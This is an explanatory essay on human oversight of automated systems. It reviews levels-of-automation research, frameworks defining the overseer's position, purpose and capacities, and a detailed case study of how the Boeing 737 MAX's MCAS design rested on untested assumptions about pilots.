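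Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the simulator experiment. The valve failed but the procedure system did not, so the crews never had to take over from failed automation. To measure situation awareness, the experimenters asked operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts, and Jamieson and Skraaning had played this down. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. Finally, the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between that and performance when automation fails.

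The objection about the valve is strong, because a procedure system that keeps working could well help a crew deal with a plant fault. Crews also met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so the fault can hardly have surprised them after the first. Still, plant operators have to deal with stuck valves, and it is useful to know that more automation did not measurably hurt these crews when they did. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's reach in real workplaces is an open question, but they reject the claim that it "has little to offer designers".

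Other control-room studies give some support to each side. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants. The more automated procedures improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness, as the lumberjack effect predicts. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. compared three levels of automation in railway signalling. Workload fell as automation rose, both on normal days and when trains were disrupted, and performance varied least at the highest level. But the automation still works when a timetable is disrupted, as it does when a valve sticks.

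The 2014 results give designers a reason to switch off the insulin program during a trial and see how nurses cope, but they don't justify assuming that nurses at level 4 will cope and nurses at level 5 will not.

### Recent tests and revisions

*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) compared two arrangements close to levels 5 and 6. In one, students approved the automation's actions. In the other, the automation acted by itself except in particular circumstances, and the students could intervene. Overall workload did not differ significantly, at 22 and 25 out of 100, but time pressure rose from 19 to 28 when the automation acted by itself.

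A designer using the ten levels would normally expect the more automated arrangement to be easier for the operator. These students may have felt more hurried because the procedure no longer waited for them, although they also reacted faster to a second task they did at the same time. The experiment measured workload and trust, so its results neither support nor weaken the argument about takeover.

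Researchers have a similar dispute about cars. Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because some earlier studies had found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others had found about the same workload as in manual driving.

Researchers have also continued to revise the scale. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered Kaber by suggesting both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) based their levels for nuclear control rooms on the steps operators take to diagnose a problem and decide what to do. These levels make it easier to identify which steps the computer has taken over, which a single number for the whole control room does not show.

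Designers still have little quantitative guidance. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025), a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, started from 8,729 sources and found that many methods published since 1983 were qualitative and descriptive. The review also describes reactors in which some safety functions rely on physical processes and need neither an operator nor a computer, so a scale that runs from people to computers doesn't cover them. In many existing reactors, for example, the nuclear reaction slows down as the reactor gets hotter.

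### Autonomy levels for AI agents

AI agents are programs that use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out multi-step tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, 2025) describes five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Like the 1978 scale, the levels run from a person who directs the work to a person who watches it.

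An approver is much like the nurse at level 5, except that the agent needs approval only at certain points, such as before a risky step. It takes the other steps by itself, so the user is at level 5 for some actions and level 7 or 8 for the rest. An observer can follow the agent's activity and stop it in an emergency. This is closest to level 6 on the older scale if the user has time to prevent an action, and to level 7 if she learns of it only afterwards.

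Naming the levels after the user is useful because it makes the designer think about what the person will do. Feng and his colleagues also separate autonomy from ability, since a highly capable agent can still ask before every step and somebody can let a poor one run unsupervised.

Assigning an agent a single level can miss differences between the four stages. Suppose an agent plans a business trip and the user must approve each payment. The agent has read 200 hotel pages, discarded 195, compared the remaining five and picked one. The user controls the payment, but she knows about the hotels only from the agent's summary. If the agent overlooked a cheaper hotel next to the meeting, she would not find out when approving the payment. A designer who wanted her to catch such errors would have to show her some of the agent's earlier work.

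### What a level leaves out

Level 6 shows how imprecise the scale is about time. In Sheridan and Verplank's original wording, the computer told the person in plenty of time to stop the action. The 2000 version allows only "a restricted time to veto", so the pump would be at level 6 whether the nurse had five minutes or ten seconds to stop it.

Two nurses at level 5 can also differ in what they see. One might see the last six hours of readings beside the proposed rate, and the other only the rate and the "accept" button. The level also does not record authority. At level 6, a nurse whose hospital requires her to telephone a doctor before pressing "stop" would have less power over the pump than a nurse who could press it without calling anyone.

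## Where the human stands, what they are for and what they can do

A hospital cannot tell from a system's level of automation whether a nurse could prevent a mistake. Several recent proposals drop both the levels and the older comparison of people with machines. They are based instead on where the person stands in a decision, what the person is there to achieve, and whether the person can achieve it.

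### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux locate a person by considering what happens if that person does nothing. If no decision can take effect, the person is a gate. They call this role constitutive, because the person's action is part of what produces the decision. If the decision takes effect anyway, but the person could have prevented, changed or overridden it, the person is a switch, and the role is corrective.

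Baum and Laux therefore draw their line between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, where the nurse's inaction goes from blocking a new insulin rate to allowing it. On the scale, this step is one more increase in the machine's authority, but they think it changes the kind of role the nurse has.

Baum and Laux sort switches by when they work. The benefits clerk with the ten-minute veto supervises synchronously, because she can stop a decision before it takes effect. The Friday reviewer's supervision is asynchronous, and the rule-setter's is anticipatory. Supervision can be slow and still synchronous. If the office held all its letters until a clerk had the chance to review them on Friday, she could still stop any of them before it went out.

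Baum and Laux restrict anticipatory supervision to limits on a live system that someone can revise after seeing how the system behaves, so not every choice an engineer makes counts. They expect it to remain workable for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to check each step.

A good supervisor may also watch a decision and rightly leave it alone. She has not affected that decision, but she would have stopped a bad one, so a log of interventions does not record much of her work.

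### How much the person's answer can change

A gate may let a person say only yes or no, or it may let them shape the whole result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes this difference using computability theory, the mathematical study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. An oracle machine is a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continues with whatever answer it receives. Here the oracle is the person, who may be mistaken or inconsistent.

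Chiodo and colleagues count a question as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. Stopping the program does not count as an output. This gives them three arrangements, which they illustrate with a program that plans a car journey:

- **Trivial monitoring.** The program asks no real queries. It shows the driver one route, and she can take it or ignore it. The route depends only on the start and destination she entered, so the program computes what mathematicians call a total function, with a fixed output for every input.
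- **Endpoint action.** The program asks one real query at the very end, and the answer is the output. It might show several routes, labelled "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a program turns a whole problem into a single question for the oracle.
- **Involved interaction.** The program asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. The driver says that she wants to visit her sibling, and the program asks when she is travelling, what she needs to bring and who is coming. It might end by suggesting the train, or a day closer to the sibling's birthday. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which each question can depend on earlier answers.

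Asking a human many questions does not guarantee that they are much involved. If a program always asks a driver the same 20 yes-or-no questions, it could in theory display a route for each of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations of answers and have the driver choose once. The two designs are mathematically very close, although no driver could use the second.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each question shows the person something about what the program is doing and gives them a chance to notice a problem. They accept that it makes responsibility harder to trace, and they warn that many small exchanges can look like influence without changing the output much.

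The human's role can also weaken without anyone changing the software. The credit-scoring company SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks used the scores to decide whether to lend. The bank formally made the final choice, but in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice found that banks relied on the scores so heavily that SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision. Chiodo and colleagues describe this as a slip from endpoint action back to trivial monitoring. They argue that asking the bank questions throughout the process would have prevented it, but concede that a bank might answer those by a fixed rule too.

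### Five classes of failure

Between 2020 and 2022, one member of the same team advised more than 25 AI startups on ethics. Developers at these startups repeatedly said that a problem would be "human error" and so not their responsibility. The team divided such failures into five classes and applied the classes to the 2019 Notre-Dame fire, where an alarm system relied on staff to confirm a fire and call for help.

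| Class of failure | Examples | At Notre-Dame |
|---|---|---|
| Machine components | Biased or wrong outputs, unexpected inputs | None identified. The system detected the fire. |
| Process and workflow | Too little time, power or support | A guard had to climb for six minutes to check the attic. The employee on duty could not reach his manager. |
| Human–machine interface | Incomplete messages, poor training | The message did not say exactly where the fire was. The employee was on his third day, and the guard went to the wrong attic. |
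| Human component | Fatigue, automation bias, lack of courage | The employee telephoned his manager and not the fire brigade. |
| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws, social pressure | French fire alarms do not alert the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts. |

More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. Baum and Laux would call the staff a gate, because no fire engine would come until a staff member telephoned. Replacing the employee would not have changed the vague message, the long climb or the callout rule.

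Chiodo and colleagues expect different arrangements to fail in different ways. A person who can only stop a program is likely to get tired or defer to it, while someone who makes a single choice at the end depends heavily on how the screen presents the options. When the person and the program interact repeatedly, roles can become unclear and small biases can add up. These predictions are plausible, but the team did not count failures, so a designer cannot use them to estimate which problem is most likely.

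### The MABA-MABA trap

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) examines why lawmakers so often add a person without settling such details. Lawmakers notice that an algorithm is inflexible, for example, and add a person because people are flexible. They assume that the combination will keep the strengths of both, a mistake Crootof and colleagues call the MABA-MABA trap. The combination can also keep the weaknesses of both, as when a slow reviewer holds up a fast program but still has too little time to think about each case.

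Giving people more control can make a system more dangerous, as the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John McCain* shows. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and allowed the sailors steering the ship to transfer control between stations without realising it. A notice showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman saw it. The ship turned unexpectedly, seemed impossible to steer and hit another vessel, killing ten sailors. Comparing the skills of sailors and computers would not have revealed this danger, which arose from how control was transferred.

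### Nine reasons to include a person

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to begin by stating what the person is for. They list nine possible roles, which can overlap.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors or bias, or fit a decision to the case | A program assumes that a patient can have a blood transfusion. The doctor knows that he is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one. |
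| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes control when the autopilot puts the aircraft into a dive. |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | A judge explains the length of a prison sentence. |
| Dignitary | To show respect for the person affected | An official hears a worker's own account before deciding her case. |
| Accountability | To have someone answer for the result | A doctor using diagnostic software keeps responsibility for the final decision. |
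| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about automation | An agency appoints a reviewer mainly so that it can say it has one. |
| Friction | To slow the system down | A regulator makes a person approve every high-speed share trade. |
| Warm body | To preserve a job | A haulage company keeps a driver in an automated truck. |
| Interface | To help people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result. |

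The role determines what powers the person needs. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions must understand how the system reached them, but does not need the power to change them. Someone the organisation includes only to take the blame may not need any power.

One person may also lack the time to fill two worthwhile roles. Suppose an official has 400 minutes to deal with 200 appeals against a program's decisions. If her role is dignitary, she should hear every appellant, which leaves two minutes for each. If her role is corrective, she might do more good by spending 20 minutes on each of the 20 most doubtful cases. If she is told only to provide "human review," she won't know which to do.

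The role people give for a human in a system can hide another role. Members of a profession may say that they need to stay in a system to catch its errors when they also want to keep their jobs. Both reasons may be genuine, but if the errors are the real concern, improving the program might be a better remedy than keeping the human. Crootof and colleagues want the job-saving reason stated openly, so that people can debate whether saving the jobs is worth the drawbacks.

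### Four conditions for effective oversight

Even a person with a clear role may be unable to perform it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for effective oversight when the overseer's job is to reduce risk. The paper does not supply tests for these conditions, but an organisation could try the ones in the last column.

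| Condition | What it means | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene ("causal power") | The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. | Order stops and overrides during trials, and record how many take effect in time. |
| Understanding ("epistemic access") | The person knows enough about the situation, the risks and the available actions. | Plant known errors, and ask what is wrong and what each possible response would do. |
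| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping their attention on the task. | Plant similar errors early and late in a shift, and compare the results. |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests. | Change the rewards or paperwork attached to overriding, and see whether decisions change. |

A stop button gives a person no power if it is broken or if the organisation ignores whoever presses it. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". Tests in realistic conditions would expose many that checking for an approval button on the screen would miss. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort this takes and whether the system recovers.

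Asking overseers how much they understand is less reliable. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one. A low self-rating of understanding might therefore partly reflect a lack of power.

Intentions are the hardest condition to test, because people can behave well while someone is watching. Intentions also depend on the job. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who must prevent unfair hiring while inviting only the best candidates to interview. If she can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper, her duties conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work could encourage better intentions, but notes that designers may be unable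 to stop someone who means harm.

Paperwork can have a similar effect. An overseer who must file a report after every override may let a wrong result stand because she fears she cannot justify changing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement, which would make the paperwork for the two choices more equal. It also recommends auditing a sample of agreements to find routine approval that would otherwise stay hidden.

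### One car, two decisions

Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is a gate for lane changes, because the car stays in its lane until she agrees. At 108 km/h the car covers 30 metres every second and could brake hard before she understood why, so she has no useful veto over emergency braking. If she can adjust how readily the car brakes, she supervises the braking in advance.

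Chiodo and colleagues would classify the lane-change request as trivial monitoring if the driver can only accept or refuse it. If the car offered her a choice of lanes and then followed her choice, her role would be closer to an endpoint action.

Her purpose may also differ between the two decisions. At a lane change, she might be there to notice a motorcyclist the sensors have missed, in which case she needs a clear view and enough time to look. If the manufacturer mainly wants a record that she authorised the manoeuvre, the button is enough. In an emergency, the car brakes without her because she is too slow, but she may still have a resilience role, which is to brake if the car fails to. For that, she has to watch the road even while the car gives her nothing to do.

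To assess a driver's capacity to supervise lane changes, researchers could run a three-hour simulator trial in which ten of the car's requests to change lanes each hour are unsafe. The trial would distinguish three problems that a count of accidents alone would not. If drivers typically refuse nine of the ten in the first hour and four in the third, they can recognise the danger but cannot sustain their attention. If they miss the same kind of hazard throughout, such as a motorcycle in the blind spot, they probably need better information. If they refuse in time and the car moves anyway, they lack the power to stop it.

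Choosing the braking setting requires a different kind of knowledge. A less sensitive setting would reduce unnecessary braking but might make the car brake too late in real danger. One driver sees too few emergencies to judge this, whereas the manufacturer can compare thousands of cars. Gaube and colleagues recommend dividing oversight into layers for this reason. People in the real-time layer deal with individual outputs, those in the systemic layer look for patterns and adjust the system, and those in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. The driver could handle lane changes while the manufacturer's engineers set safe limits for the braking.

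### Is routine approval oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues treat a human in the loop, including one who validates outputs, as a common approach to oversight. Baum and Laux disagree, holding that oversight is always a switch role because an overseer supervises a process from outside. In their view, a person who must approve every output is part of the process. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study that applies their scheme to periodic review, concludes that a gate passed as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

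Chiodo and colleagues complicate the dispute by equating trivial monitoring with being on the loop. Under their definition, a driver who can only accept or refuse a lane change would be on the loop, while Baum and Laux place her in the loop. The two teams disagree because they treat stopping a system differently. For Baum and Laux, it matters whether the lane change takes effect. Chiodo and colleagues do not count stopping as an output, so in their view a driver who can only refuse has not influenced the computation, although they still regard her safety role as crucial.

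A designer needs to ask both whether the car can change lanes without the driver, as Baum and Laux do, and how far she can shape what it does, as Chiodo and colleagues do. Someone whose approval is required may be able to say only yes or no, while someone whose intervention is optional may be able to change the plan completely.

Baum and Laux are right that pressing a button without looking is not oversight, but their stronger claim is less convincing. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. A trained driver who checks every lane change and refuses the dangerous ones appears to fit this definition, even though the car cannot change lanes without her.

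They reply that one person can be both a gate and an overseer. They warn that someone who has to keep a process moving may lose the distance needed to criticise it, and suggest adding an independent overseer at another layer or showing the person where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The warning is reasonable, but it would take experiments, not a definition, to show whether approvers catch fewer errors than separate supervisors.

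### Judgement that depends on the machine

We also cannot tell from a person's position whether she can judge independently of the system. Baum and Laux call the relationship complementary if she could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means, as when a judge weighs a risk score against her own reading of a case. They call it hybrid if her judgement depends on how the system represents the world. A doctor who has worked for years with an intensive-care warning system may have learned from it which patients look at risk, so she may share its blind spots even though she can override its alerts.

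*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, extends this problem to general-purpose AI. An officer using a narrow tool can judge whether its output makes sense given what she knows about the wider situation. A general-purpose system may do the analysis that would have given her that knowledge. She could repeat the analysis herself, but then the police force would lose the time it hoped to save.

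The objection is strongest where checking takes as long as doing the work. An officer can quickly confirm that a quotation appears in a witness statement, but may have to read every statement to find out whether a summary has left out something important. A police force could test this by comparing how long officers take with and without the summary, and by counting how many details deliberately left out of the summary they notice when checking it.

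### How much is enough

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a situation requires. Their conditions don't set thresholds either, since they call for "sufficient" understanding and "fitting" intentions. Baum and Laux require a "substantial" reduction in risk and acknowledge that no standard for "safe enough" is settled. The proposals therefore help a designer more in finding a missing ability than in deciding when she has provided enough of it.

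Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In the car, the first would be for the driver to take over safely when the system reaches its limits. The second would be for her also to recognise and refuse its unsafe lane changes. The third would be for the driver and car together to do better than either would alone. Testing the third would require trials of the driver alone, the car alone and the two together, but these proposals rest mainly on argument and case studies.

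Fewer collisions would be good evidence that a human in a corrective role is effective, but would not show whether an official had treated an appellant with respect. Crootof and colleagues describe dignity as hard to define and harder to quantify, and they do not propose a measure of it.

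## The Boeing 737 MAX: an untested assumption about pilots

In its safety assessment of the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that if an automatic system failed, the crew would recognise the failure and correct it. Crootof and colleagues call this the resilience role. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. Investigators then found that Boeing had never tested pilots on this failure as it would appear in a real cockpit.

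### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up further when the aircraft is already flying nose-high. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose when this angle is high. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training to switch to it.

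In the original design, MCAS worked in four steps:

1. It became active when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, usually soon after take-off.
2. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilot could stop or reverse this movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also tilt the stabiliser.
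4. If the angle still appeared too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS tilted the stabiliser again.

The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would lower the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, and would do so repeatedly because the false reading persisted. A pilot who pressed the trim switch only briefly would undo part of one movement before MCAS made another.

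Boeing first limited each movement to 0.6°, then raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests showed that MCAS needed larger movements at low speed. The stabiliser could tilt at most 4.2° in the nose-down direction, so two full movements without correction could take it to the end of its travel. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts nose-down electric trim on a 737, but it did not interrupt MCAS. To stop MCAS for good, the pilots had to use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. They then had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

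### Three flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a Lion Air MAX with a replacement left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21° too high. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds, during which MCAS activated 12 times, before the captain used the cutout switches. They then flew on and landed safely.

This crew had the advantage of a captain who knew about the new sensor and a third pilot riding in the cockpit. KNKT credits the third pilot with warning that the aircraft was diving. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report on its 18-month investigation, gives him a larger role, crediting his instructions with enabling the crew to regain control.

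A different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft the next morning, as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain countered it with long presses of the trim switch, then handed control to the first officer, whose presses were too short. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began reading 59° higher than the right one shortly after take-off. The crew did use the cutout switches, but by then the stabiliser was tilted nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Flight data suggest they later switched the stabiliser motor back on. They made two very short trim inputs, and five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose again. The crash killed 157 people.

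### What Boeing expected of the crew

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both foreign investigations and examined how Boeing had assessed an unwanted activation of MCAS. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions, all consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft:

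- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the column, for example by trimming.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

KNKT adds that Boeing expected pilots to respond within three seconds. Boeing therefore classified the failure as "major", a category for failures that reduce control or add to the crew's work, and less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Under this classification, Boeing did not have to trace every fault that could cause the failure, and MCAS could rely on one sensor.

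The classification also set how often the failure was allowed to happen. A major failure may occur once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one only once in 10 million. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the first crash. With two sensors on each aircraft, that is one failure in a million sensor-hours, which is acceptable for a major failure but ten times too frequent for a hazardous one. This estimate is very rough because it is based on one failure. Boeing's longer record for the 737 showed 25 false or unexplained stall warnings near take-off in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one in 10 million.

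The larger gap in the calculation was crew error. KNKT points out that the required probability analysis leaves out human error, even though manufacturers often rely on the crew to contain a failure. FAA guidance allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. If the sensor fails once in a million hours and a crew that responds badly will crash, crews can respond badly to only one failure in 1,000 to stay within that limit. The lower failure rate in the longer record would allow about one bad response in 100. Either rate would be hard to demonstrate, and Boeing had not measured how often crews would respond badly.

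### What the simulator test left out

Boeing put pilots in a simulator to assess the failure. Its engineers moved the stabiliser directly, at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column get heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how the pilots responded to the movement, regardless of its cause.

In a real failure, however, the cause matters to the pilots, because a false angle-of-attack reading also affects other systems. It sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The aircraft also uses the reading to correct the airspeed and altitude it displays, so the captain's instruments no longer match the first officer's.

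| | Simulator test | Lion Air flight 610 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers moved the stabiliser | A sensor read about 21° too high |
| Largest single movement | 0.6°, according to KNKT | 2.5° |
| Activations | One | More than 20 |
| Stall warning | None | Stick shaker from just after lift-off |
| Other warnings | None | Airspeed disagreement, altitude disagreement and a control-pressure light |

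KNKT found that Boeing never simulated the full 2.5° movement, but the NTSB notes that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after Boeing expanded MCAS in 2016, and that Boeing kept the same hazard classification. Neither account suggests that pilots in the simulator faced the false sensor reading or the alarms that came with it.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the pilot would fully correct each movement before the next. The first officer of flight 610 did not, and the force on his control column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75.

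### What the pilots had been told

Before the first crash, the flight manuals and training for the MAX did not explain MCAS. In 2016 Boeing had proposed leaving it out, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that pilots would not normally encounter it, and that they already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves without a command. An FAA rule also bars manuals from including information on matters outside the crew's control. But the crew partly controlled MCAS, because using the trim switches reset it. A pilot who did not know this could not see why the problem kept coming back.

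Boeing also relied on pilots to remember the runaway procedure from earlier 737s. The course that prepared them for the MAX did not review it.

Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Before the second crash, the Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and used them after the second activation, far sooner than the Lion Air crew that landed safely. The Ethiopian crew still lost control, so the missing information cannot fully explain the crashes.

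### What the cockpit showed them

The cockpit gave the pilots many warnings but did not show them which problem to deal with first. On flight 610 the stick shaker indicated a stall, while other instruments showed the aircraft roughly level and flying fairly fast. KNKT thought the shaker's noise might have covered the sound of the trim wheel, one of the cues Boeing expected pilots to notice.

MCAS also did not look like the runaway stabiliser that pilots had learned about. A runaway is continuous, but MCAS stopped when the pilot used the trim switches, waited five seconds and began again. The crew of flight 610 instead tried to work through the checklist for unreliable airspeed. In that checklist, pilots compare their instruments once the aircraft is stable and in trim, but MCAS kept putting it out of trim. Even if the crew had made the comparison, they would have found a difference of about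 15 knots between the two airspeeds, which is below the 20 knots that the checklist sets as the threshold for unreliable airspeed.

A warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed more directly at the fault. Boeing had intended every MAX to have one, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered the error, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the fix for a later software update. The warning might have helped the mechanics in Jakarta more than the pilots, because the test for disagreeing sensors checked the sensor's values, unlike the tests the mechanics used for disagreeing airspeed and altitude.

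### How much time they had

At its normal rate, MCAS tilted the stabiliser 0.81° in three seconds, so a pilot who reversed it then would have had a fairly small movement to correct. On flight 610 the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, so his first reaction was as fast as Boeing had assumed. But he did not use the trim switch until MCAS had run for ten seconds and tilted the stabiliser the full 2.5°, which left him about three times as much to correct.

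News reports contrasted Boeing's three seconds with the 3 minutes and 40 seconds that the earlier Lion Air crew took to work out what was wrong, and ThePrint called Boeing's assumption "wildly optimistic". The figures measure different things, since Boeing's three seconds was the time for a first response. The comparison still shows that the assessment omitted how trim affected the time available to find the cause. Pilots who kept the aircraft in trim could go on looking, but each incomplete correction reduced the time they had left.

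The three-second figure may also have been a poor guide to how quickly ordinary pilots react. KNKT quotes FAA guidance for testing autopilot failures, in which three seconds is the *minimum* time a pilot should wait after recognising a failure before starting to recover. Test pilots delay deliberately as part of a planned exercise, so the figure cannot establish how quickly a surprised airline crew will act.

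### Errors by pilots and mechanics

KNKT also identified failings by the crew. The first officer of flight 610 could not recall the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed and took a long time to find the checklist. His training records already showed trouble with checklists and aircraft handling. The captain handed him control without telling him how much trimming the aircraft needed. Neither pilot declared an emergency, and a controller who did not know how serious the problem was gave them eight heading changes.

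Others had missed chances to keep the aircraft on the ground. A repair company in Florida had probably miscalibrated the sensor. The Denpasar mechanic did not record the values from the installation test, and the photographs he offered as proof came from a different aircraft. The captain of the earlier flight reported that the instruments disagreed but left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches, which would have been the most useful details for the next crew. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* adds that 31 pages were missing from the airline's October maintenance logs.

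The investigators of the Ethiopian crash disagreed more openly. Werfelman (2023), in *Uncommanded Inputs*, reports that the Ethiopian authorities identified repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs as the probable cause. French investigators objected that the final report included too little about the crew. According to Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators*, they focused on the 75 seconds between the stick shaker and the first MCAS activation, when the warnings should already have prompted specific actions. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes that thrust stayed at its take-off setting while the crew found the aircraft increasingly hard to control. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the crew's performance mattered even more than the design.

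These errors are well documented, and better flying might have saved either aircraft. But they are a weaker defence of the safety assessment, because Boeing had to design for the pilots airlines employ, some of whom forget checklists. The NTSB cites the accepted principle that a design should limit the consequences of human error. The House committee's staff answered criticism of the pilots by pointing out that both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. Those hours show experience with the aircraft, but they are little evidence of how well the pilots could handle a failure they had never practised.

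### How the blame moved to Boeing

A month after the first crash, Fortune (2018) quoted a retired NTSB investigator who wanted to know why one crew had coped and the next had not, and why Lion Air had not repaired the aircraft. These were reasonable questions, but neither concerned Boeing's assumptions. If the inquiry had ended with those questions, the pilots might have become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

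The second crash made it much harder to attribute the problem to one airline. In September 2019 the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected. The NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so it neither blamed nor cleared them. A month later KNKT listed nine contributing factors, ordered by date rather than importance, beginning with the assumptions about pilots and ending with the crew's performance.

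In a 2020 report, the House committee's Democratic majority staff went further and blamed Boeing's engineering and management and the FAA's weak oversight. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but the report's account of the assumptions agrees with those of the two accident agencies.

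In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the case against Boeing at the government's request.

### What regulators changed

The FAA (2021) describes how it grounded the MAX after the second crash and identified the design problems Boeing had to fix. By the time it let the MAX fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared both sensors and stayed off if they disagreed. It could activate only once each time the angle became too high, and pilots could always overcome it with the column alone. The FAA also required a working sensor-disagreement warning and simulator training. These changes make an unwanted activation less likely and demand less of the pilots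 if one occurs.

To address the distracting alarms, a law passed in December 2022 requires every MAX to have an additional source of angle-of-attack information and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker. Airlines must install both no later than three years after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, the largest model.

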